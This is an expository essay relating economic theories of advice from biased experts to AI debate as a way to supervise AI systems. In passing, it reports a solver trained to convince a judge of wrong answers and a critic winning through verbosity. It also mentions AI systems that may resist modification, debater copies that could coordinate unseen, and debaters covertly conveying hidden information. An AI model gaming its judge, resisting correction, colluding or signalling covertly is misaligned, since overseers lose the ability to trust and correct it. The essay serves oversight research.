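# Competing Biased Experts and AI Debate: What Economic Models of Advice Imply for Supervising AI

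## Two models of a judge who questions rival experts

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides which one won. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a closely related situation, in which someone must make a decision based on advice from better-informed people who care about the outcome. Researchers in both fields want to know how much the judge can learn. Their answers differ, largely because they make different assumptions about what the advisers want and what the judge can check.

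The shared difficulty is that the people or systems with the knowledge may gain by misleading whoever relies on them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that has carried out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many small choices, and some of them can break rules that nobody thought to write down. For instance, the agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then analyse whichever looks most surprising. Even a specialist would struggle to check the full output directly. The overseer could ask the agent whether its work is sound, but the answer is of little use unless the agent has a reason to tell the truth. A second agent brought in to criticise the first also has its own incentives.

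*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists as an open problem how economists' results on strategic disclosure bear on AI debate, and under what assumptions debate fails. UK AISI also funds a project in which the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to controlling advanced AI.

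### One expert with a bias

Most later work builds on an economic model with a single adviser. Here, the judge is the less informed party who makes the decision, and an expert is an informed adviser who cares what the judge decides. The expert's words are cheap talk if they cost nothing, bind no one and can be said whether or not they are true.

Cheap talk can carry information when the speaker's preferences depend on the facts. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm that has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the hard one, she wants what the firm wants and tells it the truth. If the demanding job instead pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able in either case, and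 the firm learns nothing from her claim.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the case where the two parties' interests partly overlap. In the standard textbook version of their model, the state is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the expert sees it. The expert sends a message, and the judge reads it and chooses a decision y. The judge's payoff is −(y − θ)², so the judge wants the decision to match the state. The expert's payoff is −(y − (θ + b))², where the bias b is how much higher than θ the expert wants the decision to be. Both sides know b. Because the errors are squared, a large miss lowers either party's payoff far more than a small one.

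Suppose a minister must decide what share of a fund to spend on a flood barrier, and an engineer, who knows the right share, always wants to spend a tenth of the fund more than that, so b = 0.1. If the minister believed the engineer's reports, an engineer who knew the right share was 0.3 would report 0.4 and get the budget she wanted. The minister could subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the engineer would report 0.5. As Farrell and Rabin point out, no fixed discount solves this, since the expert can always add the discount back.

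Vague messages can be credible even when precise ones cannot. Suppose the engineer can say only "low" or "high", and both she and the minister understand "low" to mean a share below 0.3. The minister spends the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the true share is 0.2, the engineer wants a budget of 0.3. Saying "low" gives her 0.15 too little and saying "high" gives her 0.35 too much, so she truthfully says "low". If the share is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two budgets, so she is indifferent. Above 0.3 she prefers to say "high", which is then also the truth.

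The bias makes the ranges uneven. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) shows that in this version of the model each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.1 the widths are 0.3 and 0.7, and a third range will not fit between 0 and 1. A bias of 0.05 leaves room for three ranges and a bias of 0.01 for seven. At 0.25 or more only one remains, and the judge learns nothing from the message. Crawford and Sobel proved that under much more general preferences, too, the expert in every equilibrium reveals, in effect, only which range the state lies in. If the two sides settle on the equilibrium with the most ranges, the judge does better the closer their preferences are.

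The lost information hurts both the minister and the engineer. In the flood example, the minister's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 with no advice and zero if the engineer reported the state exactly. The engineer's average loss is always the minister's plus b², which is 0.01 here, so before learning the state she too would prefer to be bound to report it exactly. But she cannot bind herself, and once she knows the state, she has an incentive to exaggerate.

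Much also depends on the state being a continuous quantity. Wolitzky takes a case with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. An expert who sees 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the resulting decision is 1/16 from her ideal, while the honest one is 3/16 away. With a bias below 1/8, the smallest available lie would overshoot her ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, and full revelation, in which the judge always decides as if fully informed, becomes possible. A slight bias may therefore do no harm when the judge is choosing among a few widely separated answers.

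### What "equilibrium" means here

All these results describe equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. When one side has private information, economists usually use a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every player acts optimally at every point given its beliefs and updates those beliefs on evidence using Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

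An equilibrium in this sense is only a consistent pattern of behaviour, and Farrell and Rabin warn against treating it as a forecast. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the judge ignores all messages and the expert, knowing this, sends messages unrelated to the truth. The job example has one even when Sally and the firm want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd in that case, because people who share a language start from the ordinary meanings of words, but the definition of equilibrium does not exclude it. So any claim that advisers "will" reveal something depends partly on which equilibrium we assume.

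According to Krishna and Morgan's encyclopedia entry *Cheap Talk* (2018), a judge can get more information from a biased expert through longer conversation, contracts with the expert, or advice from additional experts. Under some conditions, a second biased expert is enough for full revelation. AI debate also adds a second adviser, and it changes both advisers' incentives.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Its simplest form works as follows.

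1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

The last step makes debate a zero-sum game between the two debaters, meaning that one's gain is exactly the other's loss. The judge's interests do not enter the payoffs. This matters because, as Wolitzky notes, no equilibrium of a zero-sum game between an expert and the judge is worth more to either side than babbling. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to oppose each other instead, so that each has a motive to expose the other.

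Irving and colleagues use the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who heard no more would choose Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Bali is better than Alaska. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than giving the judge a full survey of beaches, prices and climates. If both are strong players, the outcome is evidence about all the arguments they left out. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which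 a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder questions by judging a debate than by checking answers directly.

Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on what they call their central claim, that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical matter and accept that it may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Unlike a lawyer, who may have to argue for a guilty client, a debater never has to defend a falsehood, because it picks its own answer and can agree with its opponent's. They suggest telling the judge that "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

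### Debate as a way to train

Debate can be used to answer hard questions, but its inventors intended it mainly for training. The judge's verdict becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts an AI system towards behaviour that earned it reward before. One model typically plays both sides, much as Go programs improve by playing themselves. After training, users can stop the game at the second step, taking the model's opening answer without holding a debate. The prospect of a debate is supposed to have already shaped that answer.

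For debate to work, the equilibrium has to be honest and training has to be able to reach it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explicitly require both in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. No dishonest answer may earn more than an honest one at the game's equilibrium, and this must still hold when the debaters have realistic limits on computation. They also need human judgments to reward correct answers reliably enough, and some assurance that the model is not avoiding strategies that would earn reward in order to keep training from reinforcing them.

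In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) put this procedure into practice at Google DeepMind. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker AI model, which was not updated during training, acted as judge. It voted eight times on each exchange, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so a solver that won six votes received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge-based rewards did not use the correct answers, which the researchers kept to check whether the winning solutions were right. When they trained a solver without a critic, its rewards rose but its accuracy soon fell, as it learned to convince the judge that wrong solutions were right. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without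 a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The gain depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, which the judge mistook for quality.

A developer who finds that the critic is winning by being verbose can change the rules and train again. Economists seldom have that option, since they take the expert's bias as given. UK AISI points out this difference, but adds that an AI system aware of its training may act to avoid being modified.

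### The assumptions side by side

Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, sorts most economic theories of direct communication into two families. In cheap talk, an adviser can send any message, whatever the truth. In the other family, claims are verifiable, meaning that an adviser can make a claim only if it is true or that the judge can detect a false one, so advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. AI debate has elements of both. Debaters can assert anything, but when the question concerns a document or image too large for the judge to take in, Irving and colleagues let them show the judge small pieces of it, which must be genuine. Debate is not useful if the evidence is never revealed, as when two debaters argue over whether a coin landed heads and nobody ever uncovers the coin.

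The judges also differ. Crawford and Sobel's judge knows the expert's bias, correctly accounts for it when interpreting each message, and makes the best decision given what the message reveals. A debate judge follows instructions and names a winner, and Irving and colleagues worry that a human judge may keep a false belief no matter what the debaters say.

Debate theorists have also moved away from relying on Nash equilibrium alone, as they did in 2018. Li and colleagues study debaters with limited computing power who can draw on human judgments only by submitting questions and reading the answers. In their protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, which in work on debate means that its guarantee holds whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol for the same class of problems offered only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the second debater has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy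 the first might use. That reply may depend on the first debater's strategy in complicated ways, and Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be harder to reach by training.

| Assumption | Cheap talk with one biased expert (1982) | AI debate (2018 and later protocols) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | The expert cares about the decision and wants it higher than the judge does by a known bias b | Each debater cares only about being declared the winner; the debaters' payoffs are zero-sum |
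| Verifiability | None: every message is available in every state | Assertions are free, but material shown from the question must be genuine, and the opponent can challenge any statement |
| Cost of evidence | None: the expert already knows the state and talks for free | None in the 2018 analysis, apart from a limit on length; later work limits the debaters' computation |
| The judge | Perfectly rational, knows the bias, chooses the decision that is best for itself | A person or weaker AI system, possibly biased, who follows instructions and picks a winner |
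| Equilibrium | Perfect Bayesian, usually the most informative one; babbling always exists too | Nash in 2018; later protocols use a dominant strategy or a Stackelberg equilibrium |

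## What two biased experts reveal when nothing can be checked

A judge who does not trust one expert can ask another. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) notes that when no message carries a direct penalty and the judge cannot check any of them, the gain from asking a second expert depends on what the experts want, how many dimensions the question has and when each expert reports. The standard analysis is *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001). It keeps the setting of the flood barrier example, including these conditions on messages, a state between 0 and 1 and squared losses, and adds a second expert who also knows the state exactly. The experts report in public and in turn, so the second hears the first before reporting. Everyone knows both biases.

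Krishna and Morgan proved that when each expert reports only once, full revelation is impossible in any perfect Bayesian equilibrium. How close the judge can get to full revelation depends mostly on whether the experts have opposing biases, which pull the judge in opposite directions, or like biases, which pull the judge in the same direction.

### Opposing biases

Suppose the engineer now wants to spend 1/12 of the fund more than the right share, and the minister also consults a treasury official who wants to spend 1/12 less. Consulted alone, the engineer can credibly say only whether the right share is below or above 1/3, and the official can credibly say only whether it is below or above 2/3. In both cases the minister's expected loss, the average squared error, is 0.028.

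If the minister listens to both, one equilibrium divides the possible shares into three ranges, with boundaries at 2/9 and 7/9. The engineer speaks first and says either "low" or "not low". If she says "not low", the official says whether the share is high. The minister spends 1/9 if the share is reported as low, 1/2 if it is neither low nor high, and 8/9 if it is high. The expected loss falls to 0.016.

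The engineer could not draw the upper line herself. When the true share is 0.7, which is in the middle range, she would like 0.783. That is much closer to 8/9 than to 1/2, so she would say "high". The official would like 0.617 and truthfully says "not high". Each expert is believed on the distinction where their own bias gives them no reason to lie.

The official's report also makes the engineer's more credible. Suppose the true share is 0.25, so the engineer wants 0.333. Without the official, "not low" would cover everything from 2/9 to 1, and the minister would spend 0.611. Saying "low" would get her 1/9, which is closer to what she wants, so she would falsely say "low". When the official's report rules out the high states, "not low" leads to a budget of 1/2, which is closer still, so she prefers to tell the truth.

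AI debate also relies on opposition. Like the engineer's admission that the share is low, a debater's concession carries weight because it goes against the speaker's interest. But the engineer has a reason to make such admissions. Her ideal is only 1/12 above the right share, so a budget far above that share is bad for her too. A debater rewarded for winning lacks this reason, because it loses nothing when the judge makes a large mistake in its favour.

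### When to believe a correction

The minister can do much better than three ranges by using the official as a check on the engineer's exact figure. The engineer names a share, and the official either agrees or proposes another. In Krishna and Morgan's construction, the minister accepts the official's correction unless it is self-serving, meaning that the official would gain from it even if the engineer's report were true.

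Suppose the engineer reports 0.6. If that were true, the official would want a budget of 0.517. Correcting the figure to 0.5 would bring the budget closer to that, so he would propose it whether or not the engineer was lying, and the minister ignores it. But 0.4 is further from 0.517 than 0.6 is, so he would propose that correction only if the engineer had exaggerated, and the minister accepts it. In general, when the official's bias is 1/12, the minister accepts his downward corrections only if they lower the engineer's figure by at least 1/6.

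This is enough to stop the engineer from exaggerating. If the true share is 0.5 and she reports 0.6, the official proposes 0.417, the share he wants, and gets it. The engineer would have done better by reporting 0.5. If she exaggerates less, reporting 0.6 when the truth is 0.55, the official proposes 0.433, the highest correction the minister will accept, and she again gets less than she would have by telling the truth. Both corrections are below the true share, but the prospect of them leads her to report honestly, so the official never has to make one.

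The test stops working near the bottom of the scale. If the engineer reports 0.1, an acceptable correction would have to be below zero, and the minister has no reason to spend a negative amount whatever she believes. So the engineer can exaggerate safely when the share is below 1/6. There is still an equilibrium in which the engineer says only that such a share is below 1/6, and the minister spends 1/12. If the share is higher, the minister learns the exact share. The expected loss is about 0.0004.

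Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Something similar holds here, since the engineer is honest because of what the official would say if she were not. But the minister judges the official's objection by his bias, which she knows exactly, and never looks at his reasons. She works out whether he would have made the same objection to a true report. If she applied this test to a debater who gains from any successful objection, she would have to ignore everything it said, so a debate judge has to assess the objection on its content.

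### Extremists

The unrevealed region at the bottom of the scale is twice as wide as the second expert's bias, so the region covers every state when the bias reaches 1/2. Krishna and Morgan call such an expert an extremist. An official with a bias of −1/2 or lower prefers a budget of zero to the correct one in every state. Every cut he suggests therefore serves his own interest, and the minister learns nothing from it.

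Two extremists with opposite biases convey no information, which Krishna and Morgan call the crossfire effect. Opposed experts are therefore informative only if at least one of them cares somewhat about getting the decision right.

That expert need not be useful alone. For example, if the judge consults only one of two experts with biases of 0.3 and −0.3, the expected loss is 0.083, the same as with no advice. If the judge hears both and applies the self-serving test to the second, the judge can learn every state above 0.6 exactly, and the expected loss falls to 0.018.

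If only one of the two is an extremist, the order of speaking matters. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in an earlier draft of *A Model of Expertise*, found that combining the experts' advice brings no benefit when the extremist speaks last. The judge has to evaluate the last speaker's corrections, so the more moderate expert should speak last.

Order also matters in debate, but for a different reason. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes a simplified debate in which the two sides take turns revealing true facts and the judge updates correctly on each one. The side that speaks second has an advantage because it can choose its facts after seeing the other side's. Kovařík and Carey therefore choose the first speaker at random, which is fair to two debaters with mirror-image aims. If one expert were moderate and the other extreme, the extremist would speak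 last half the time.

The crossfire effect should worry supporters of debate more than any other result in Krishna and Morgan's paper. A debater that wants the judge to accept its answer, whether or not it is true, looks far more like an extremist than like an engineer with a bias of 1/12. How close the resemblance is depends on exactly what the debater is rewarded for, and establishing it needs a separate proof.

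### Like biases

The results are much less encouraging when both experts want to push the decision the same way. Suppose the engineer has a bias of only 1/40. If she is the only adviser, she can tell the minister which of four ranges the share is in, with widths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the minister's expected loss is 0.0083. Suppose the minister also consults a building contractor who wants 1/9 more than the right share. In one equilibrium where both experts' reports matter, the engineer says whether the share is above or below 0.452, and if it is below, the contractor says whether it is below 0.004. The expected loss is 0.0212, about two and a half times as high as with the engineer alone.

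The contractor makes things worse because the range above his line must be much wider than the range below it, by 4/9 under the same arithmetic as for a single expert. The engineer's top range must be wider still, by another 0.1, which leaves no room on the scale for more lines. Without the contractor, the engineer could draw three lines instead of one.

The contractor is also useless as a check, because when the engineer exaggerates slightly, the contractor wants an even higher figure and has no reason to object. The minister can always get back to 0.0083 by ignoring him, but Krishna and Morgan proved that she cannot do better than by consulting the less biased expert alone. In the 1999 draft, they point out that before the state is known, even the more biased expert would prefer her to consult only the less biased one.

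Debate's zero-sum reward is meant to rule this case out. If two AI systems reviewing the same work both benefited from its approval, a second favourable review would add nothing. Rewarding each system only when the other loses gives it a reason to object, but only to the extent that training makes the systems want what is rewarded. If both still care about the decision itself and lean the same way, the problem from the contractor example returns.

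### One more round

Krishna and Morgan then let the first expert rebut the second. If the biases are opposing and their sizes add up to no more than 1/2, this single rebuttal makes full revelation possible. For the engineer and the official, the sum is 1/6, which is within the limit.

The rebuttal repairs the test where it failed, at the bottom of the scale. Suppose the true share is 0.05 and the engineer reports 0.10. The official says 0.05. His correction is self-serving, because he would also want 0.05 if the truth were 0.10, so without a rebuttal the minister would have to ignore it. With a rebuttal, she can let the engineer's reply settle the matter:

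- If the engineer concedes, the minister spends 0.05.
- If the engineer insists, the minister spends 0.217, which is more than either expert asked for.

When the truth is 0.05, the engineer wants 0.133. Both budgets miss that by the same amount, so she has no reason to insist and gains nothing by exaggerating. When the truth is 0.10, she wants 0.183 and clearly prefers to insist. The official can foresee this, so he doesn't object if her report of 0.10 is honest. Objecting would bring him 0.217, which he likes even less than 0.10.

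The limit of 1/2 on the combined biases comes from the budget for insisting. That budget must exceed the official's figure by twice the engineer's bias to make her indifferent when he is right. The rebuttal is needed only when the official reports a figure below twice his own bias. If the two biases together exceed 1/2, the required budget can therefore be more than 1, which is the whole fund, and the minister has no reason to spend that much.

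When both experts are biased in the same direction, an extra round does not produce full revelation. The first expert can reply only if the second has objected, and neither wants to object to an exaggeration that suits them both.

Of all the results in the paper, this one looks most like debate, in which one side makes a claim, the other objects, and the first replies. In Irving and colleagues' version, the exchange runs until one side resigns, much as the engineer chooses between conceding and insisting. But the engineer concedes because insisting on a false claim would bring her a budget too large even for her, whereas a debater that resigns has lost and can't do worse by carrying on. For debate to work, the next statement has to expose the lie to the judge. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the minister never examines the claim and learns the truth from the engineer's choice.

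The minister's response is also odd. She spends 0.217 when one expert has said 0.10 and the other 0.05. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, she must believe that this is the best decision. She can believe this because the exchange never happens if everyone plays as expected, and Bayes' rule does not restrict beliefs after events that had no chance of occurring.

She can respond this way only because she is free to choose any budget. In a legislature, committees act as the experts, and the rules may restrict what the full chamber can do with their proposals. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001), a companion article, finds that committees with opposing biases can bring the chamber to a fully efficient outcome under an "open rule", which lets it choose any policy. Under a "closed rule", where the chamber must accept the proposal or keep the status quo, some inefficiency always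 remains. A debate judge is similarly restricted, because the judge must pick one of the two answers offered. But debaters know this when they choose their answers, and a debater gains by offering a better answer than its opponent's if the judge can recognise it.

### Reports made at the same time

In Krishna and Morgan's model, the experts hear each other. If they instead report simultaneously or in private, the judge can compare two independent accounts of the same fact, and full revelation may be possible without any rebuttal.

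This is easiest to see when both experts are biased in the same direction, the case where having them speak in turn didn't help. Suppose the engineer and the contractor both want the minister to spend too much. Each submits a sealed figure, and the minister believes the lower one. If the contractor is honest, the engineer gains nothing by exaggerating, and a figure below the truth would only shrink the budget. The same reasoning applies to the contractor, so if each expects the other to be honest, neither can do better than telling the truth, however large their biases.

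When the experts have opposing biases, the minister needs a more elaborate response to disagreement. A draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) showed that full revelation is possible exactly when the sizes of the two biases add up to at most half the length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 1/2, the same as for the rebuttal.

If the engineer, whose bias is 1/12, writes 0.6 and the treasury official, whose bias is −1/12, writes 0.5, the minister knows that one of them has lied but not which. If the truth is 0.5, the engineer has lied, and the minister must rule out any budget between 0.5 and 0.667 because it would reward her. If the truth is 0.6, the official has lied, and the same reasoning rules out any budget between 0.433 and 0.6. A budget of 0.4 or 0.7 would punish whichever of them lied. The lengths of the two ranges are twice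 the size of the engineer's bias and twice the size of the official's. If the sizes of the biases add up to no more than 1/2, the ranges can never cover the whole scale, so the minister can always find a budget that doesn't reward the liar.

Battaglini does not find these equilibria plausible. When the reports are 0.5 and 0.6, the minister is supposed to conclude that the truth is 0.4 or 0.7. If experts occasionally make honest mistakes, they will sometimes disagree without either of them lying, and Bayes' rule then determines what she should believe. Battaglini proved that once each expert has even a tiny chance of observing the wrong state, honest reporting by both is no longer an equilibrium on a one-dimensional scale, whether their biases run in the same direction or in opposite directions. Sealing the figures also fails if the engineer and the contractor meet beforehand and agree to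 add the same amount, because neither has any reason to break the agreement. Economists have since found some equilibria that come close to full revelation despite small errors, for cases in which the range of possible states is large compared with the biases.

The best timing varies across other models. In *Advice from Multiple Experts*, Ming Li studied an example in which each expert's bias is private information. Simultaneous advice was the most efficient, followed by advice in turn, and then by an arrangement in which the second expert can only block the first one's message. By contrast, Evans and Reiche's *Sequential Communication* found that public advice in turn was always best for the judge in a case with three possible decisions, one biased expert and one unbiased one. Sometimes the unbiased expert should go first so that he is, in effect, silenced. *Separating the Wheat from the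 Chaff* (2026) is closer to debate, because its judge is trying to tell an expert from a quack. When the second speaker can hear the first, the judge may do worse under honest reporting than with simultaneous reports, which no other order of speaking would improve on.

Debate mixes simultaneous and sequential moves. In Kovařík and Carey's version, the debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then argue in turn. Irving and colleagues also suggest having both sides make each statement at the same time, as one remedy if going first or second turns out to be an advantage, though they expect the resulting game to be noisier or harder to learn. The economists separate the experts for a different reason, so that two independently prepared accounts can be checked against each other. This check is weaker when the debaters are copies of one model, because they may make the same mistakes and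 may be able to predict each other's answers well enough to coordinate without communicating.

### Decisions with two dimensions

So far the experts have disagreed about a single number. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 2002) proved that when a decision has two or more dimensions, two experts can almost always reveal everything, however large their biases. The judge learns the truth by believing each expert only on matters where that expert has no reason to lie.

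Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, illustrate the idea with a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education, a right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military, and neither has a bias about healthcare. The policymaker takes the military figure from the left-wing analyst and the education figure from the right-wing one, and gives the rest to healthcare. The left-wing analyst cannot affect education spending and can only move money between the military and healthcare. She agrees with the policymaker about that split, so she tells the truth. The right-wing analyst tells the truth for the same reason.

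In the general version, the decision is a point on a plane, and each expert's bias is an arrow from the correct point to the one that expert prefers. Each expert also has a line that passes through the correct point at right angles to their arrow. The correct point is the closest point on that line to the expert's ideal, so the expert will choose it if the other expert's honest report confines the decision to the line. The two experts' lines cross only at the correct point, as long as their arrows do not lie along one straight line.

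This equilibrium avoids the problems of the one-dimensional ones. The two experts answer different questions, so their reports cannot contradict each other, and the judge never has to invent a belief to punish an expert. The equilibrium also survives small errors. Battaglini shows that, with squared losses, the experts cannot both gain by agreeing on their reports beforehand. Neither expert needs to know exactly what the other wants, provided the judge knows both biases.

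Ambrus and Takahashi found that the result depends on decisions being unlimited. Real budgets cannot be negative, so the two analysts' figures may add up to more than the whole budget. The policymaker then has contradictory reports and must decide how to respond. When the possible decisions are bounded, large enough biases make full revelation impossible again, unless they point in similar directions. For example, if the possible decisions form a disc with a radius of 1 and the biases point in different directions, full revelation is possible only if neither bias is longer than 1. On this view, the number of dimensions matters less than whether the judge's options have limits.

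Laboratory results are mixed. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, had people play games based on Battaglini's construction, with two possible values on each of two dimensions. They confirmed that a judge can extract more information from two senders than from one in this setting, though the amount depended on factors such as how many messages the senders could choose from. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested a setting where theory allows full revelation. Participants achieved it only in particular cases. Senders usually conveyed partial information and tended to exaggerate.

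Battaglini's construction, in which the judge questions each expert only on points where it has nothing to gain by lying, does not work in standard AI debate. It fails when the two experts' biases lie along one line, as they do in a zero-sum game, where whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. The construction might work in other settings, since many questions put to AI systems have several dimensions, but the overseer would need systems whose interests do not lie along one line, and would have to know what those interests were.

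Debaters may still have interests beyond winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that many different sets of correct claims can support a correct verdict, and that the debaters choose which claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In a debate protocol with cross-examination, they found that debaters could disclose a substantial amount about a hidden variable while performing acceptably on the task. Two debaters could therefore be fully opposed over the verdict and still share an interest in what else their arguments convey. On that second dimension, they would be in the same position as the engineer and the contractor.

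## Debaters who care only about winning

Two opposed extremists, who each want a particular decision, tell the judge nothing. Debaters want only to be declared the winner, and what the judge can learn from two of them depends heavily on who picks the answers they defend. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters pick their own answers. In their first experiments, however, Irving and colleagues made one debater argue for the truth and the other for a lie. This simpler arrangement is a useful benchmark.

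### Assigned answers

Suppose the answer to a question is either yes or no, and the judge starts out 70% confident that it is yes. Alice must argue for yes and Bob for no. Both know the truth, but each wants only to win and can say anything, true or false. If the judge cannot check anything and has no other information, the judge learns nothing from the debate.

1. Take any rule the judge might use to reach a verdict. For every possible exchange, the rule gives some probability that Alice wins, and Bob's probability is one minus that.
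2. The debaters can make the same statements, with the same effect on the verdict, whether the answer is yes or no. They therefore play the same zero-sum game in both cases.
3. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives a player the same expected payoff. Call Alice's v. She wins with probability v when she is right and with probability v when she is wrong.
4. The judge is right with probability 0.7v + 0.3(1 − v), which equals 0.3 + 0.4v. This is highest when v = 1, so that the judge always answers yes, and even then it is only 0.7.

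If the rule treats the two sides evenly, v is 0.5 and the judge is right half the time, which is less often than if the judge had skipped the debate and answered yes.

A cleverer rule doesn't help. Suppose the judge has noticed that honest people admit the weak points in their case, so it favours whichever side admits more. Alice and Bob can each admit weak points whether or not they are right, and once both have learned to do it, the judge can no longer use the rule to tell who is right.

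Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents*, prove a more general result about decisions between two options, where one informed party always wants the first and the other always wants the second. If the parties' information is correlated closely enough, the only rules under which they report honestly are those that ignore their reports. This covers debaters who both know the answer and debaters who are unsure, for example if each has a separate hint that is right 80% of the time. The size of the stakes makes no difference, as long as each party still prefers its own side to win.

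The result has an exception when the two parties know unrelated things. For example, two sealed envelopes are each equally likely to hold a red or a blue card, and a judge wants to know whether the colours match. Alice has looked into one envelope and Bob into the other. Alice wins if the judge says the colours match, and Bob wins if the judge says they differ. If the judge believes both reports, Alice has an even chance of winning whatever she says, because she doesn't know what Bob will report. Bob is in the same position, so both may as well be honest, in which case the judge always gets the right answer.

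The exception is fragile. If the cards differ 60% of the time, Alice can infer from a red card that Bob's is probably blue. By claiming to have seen blue, she raises her chance of winning from 40% to 60%. Kattwinkel and colleagues show that any such correlation, however slight, rules out every informative rule in this example. Two AI systems that have read the same material have highly correlated evidence, unlike the independent cards in the envelopes, so a designer who wanted to use the exception would have to give them separate evidence and keep it separate.

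### Chosen answers

Now suppose Alice and Bob each choose an answer, as in the 2018 proposal, and the judge adopts the winner's answer. If their answers match, each wins with probability one half, and if they differ, the judge tosses a coin to pick the winner.

In one equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth and the judge is always right. Neither gains by lying, because a debater who switched to lying would still win half the time. For the same reason, there is a second equilibrium in which both give the false answer and the judge is always wrong. The judge cannot correct for this by choosing the opposite answer, because neither debater has offered it. In a third equilibrium, both debaters say yes whatever the truth, and the judge is right 70% of the time.

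The honest equilibrium also depends on the coin being fair. Suppose the judge initially thought yes was more likely and sides with yes in 60% of disagreements. When the truth is no, a debater can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by switching to yes. Honesty is then no longer an equilibrium, and both debaters always say yes.

Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting only if every equilibrium leads to a true answer, so debate without information fails their test. They also show that debaters who can foresee how an argument would go will choose answers according to their chances of winning it, and that a debate with assigned answers measures those chances.

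Letting debaters choose their own answers can make a small advantage for the truth very valuable. Suppose the side assigned the true answer wins 60% of the time, so the judge is right 60% of the time. If the debaters choose their own answers instead, a debater facing an honest opponent wins 50% of the time by agreeing and 40% by lying, and one facing a liar wins 60% by telling the truth. Both will therefore be honest, and the judge will always be right.

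But debaters can have reason to lie on some questions even if the true side wins most debates. If the true side wins 80% of the time on three quarters of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, it wins 67.5% overall. Debaters who can tell the two kinds of question apart will still lie on the second kind, because the false side usually wins there.

So far we have assumed that both debaters know everything relevant. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (Kartik, Squintani and Tinn, 2024) studies what happens when each knows something different. Its main example is an election in which two candidates each have a noisy estimate of the best policy, commit to a policy and care only about winning. If the candidates choose their policies at the same time, and their information satisfies a fairly general condition on how it is related, the voter does no better in any equilibrium than if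 one candidate's information were used well and the other's were ignored.

For example, suppose the best policy is a number that varies around zero with a variance of 1, and each candidate's estimate of it has an independent error with a variance of 1. The voter's expected squared error is 1 with no information and would be 0.33 if the policy reflected both estimates. In the best equilibrium, one candidate proposes the best policy given its own estimate and always wins, while the other proposes zero, and the voter's expected squared error is 0.5.

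If both candidates were honest, the voter would reward exaggeration, so each candidate would have a reason to propose something more extreme than it believes is right. Suppose their raw estimates of the best policy are 2 and 1.6. An honest candidate allows for error by proposing half its estimate, so the proposals are 1 and 0.8. But a voter who works out both estimates from the proposals has twice as much evidence as either candidate that the best policy is well above zero. The voter's best guess is 1.2, which is closer to 1 than to 0.8, so the candidate proposing 1 wins.

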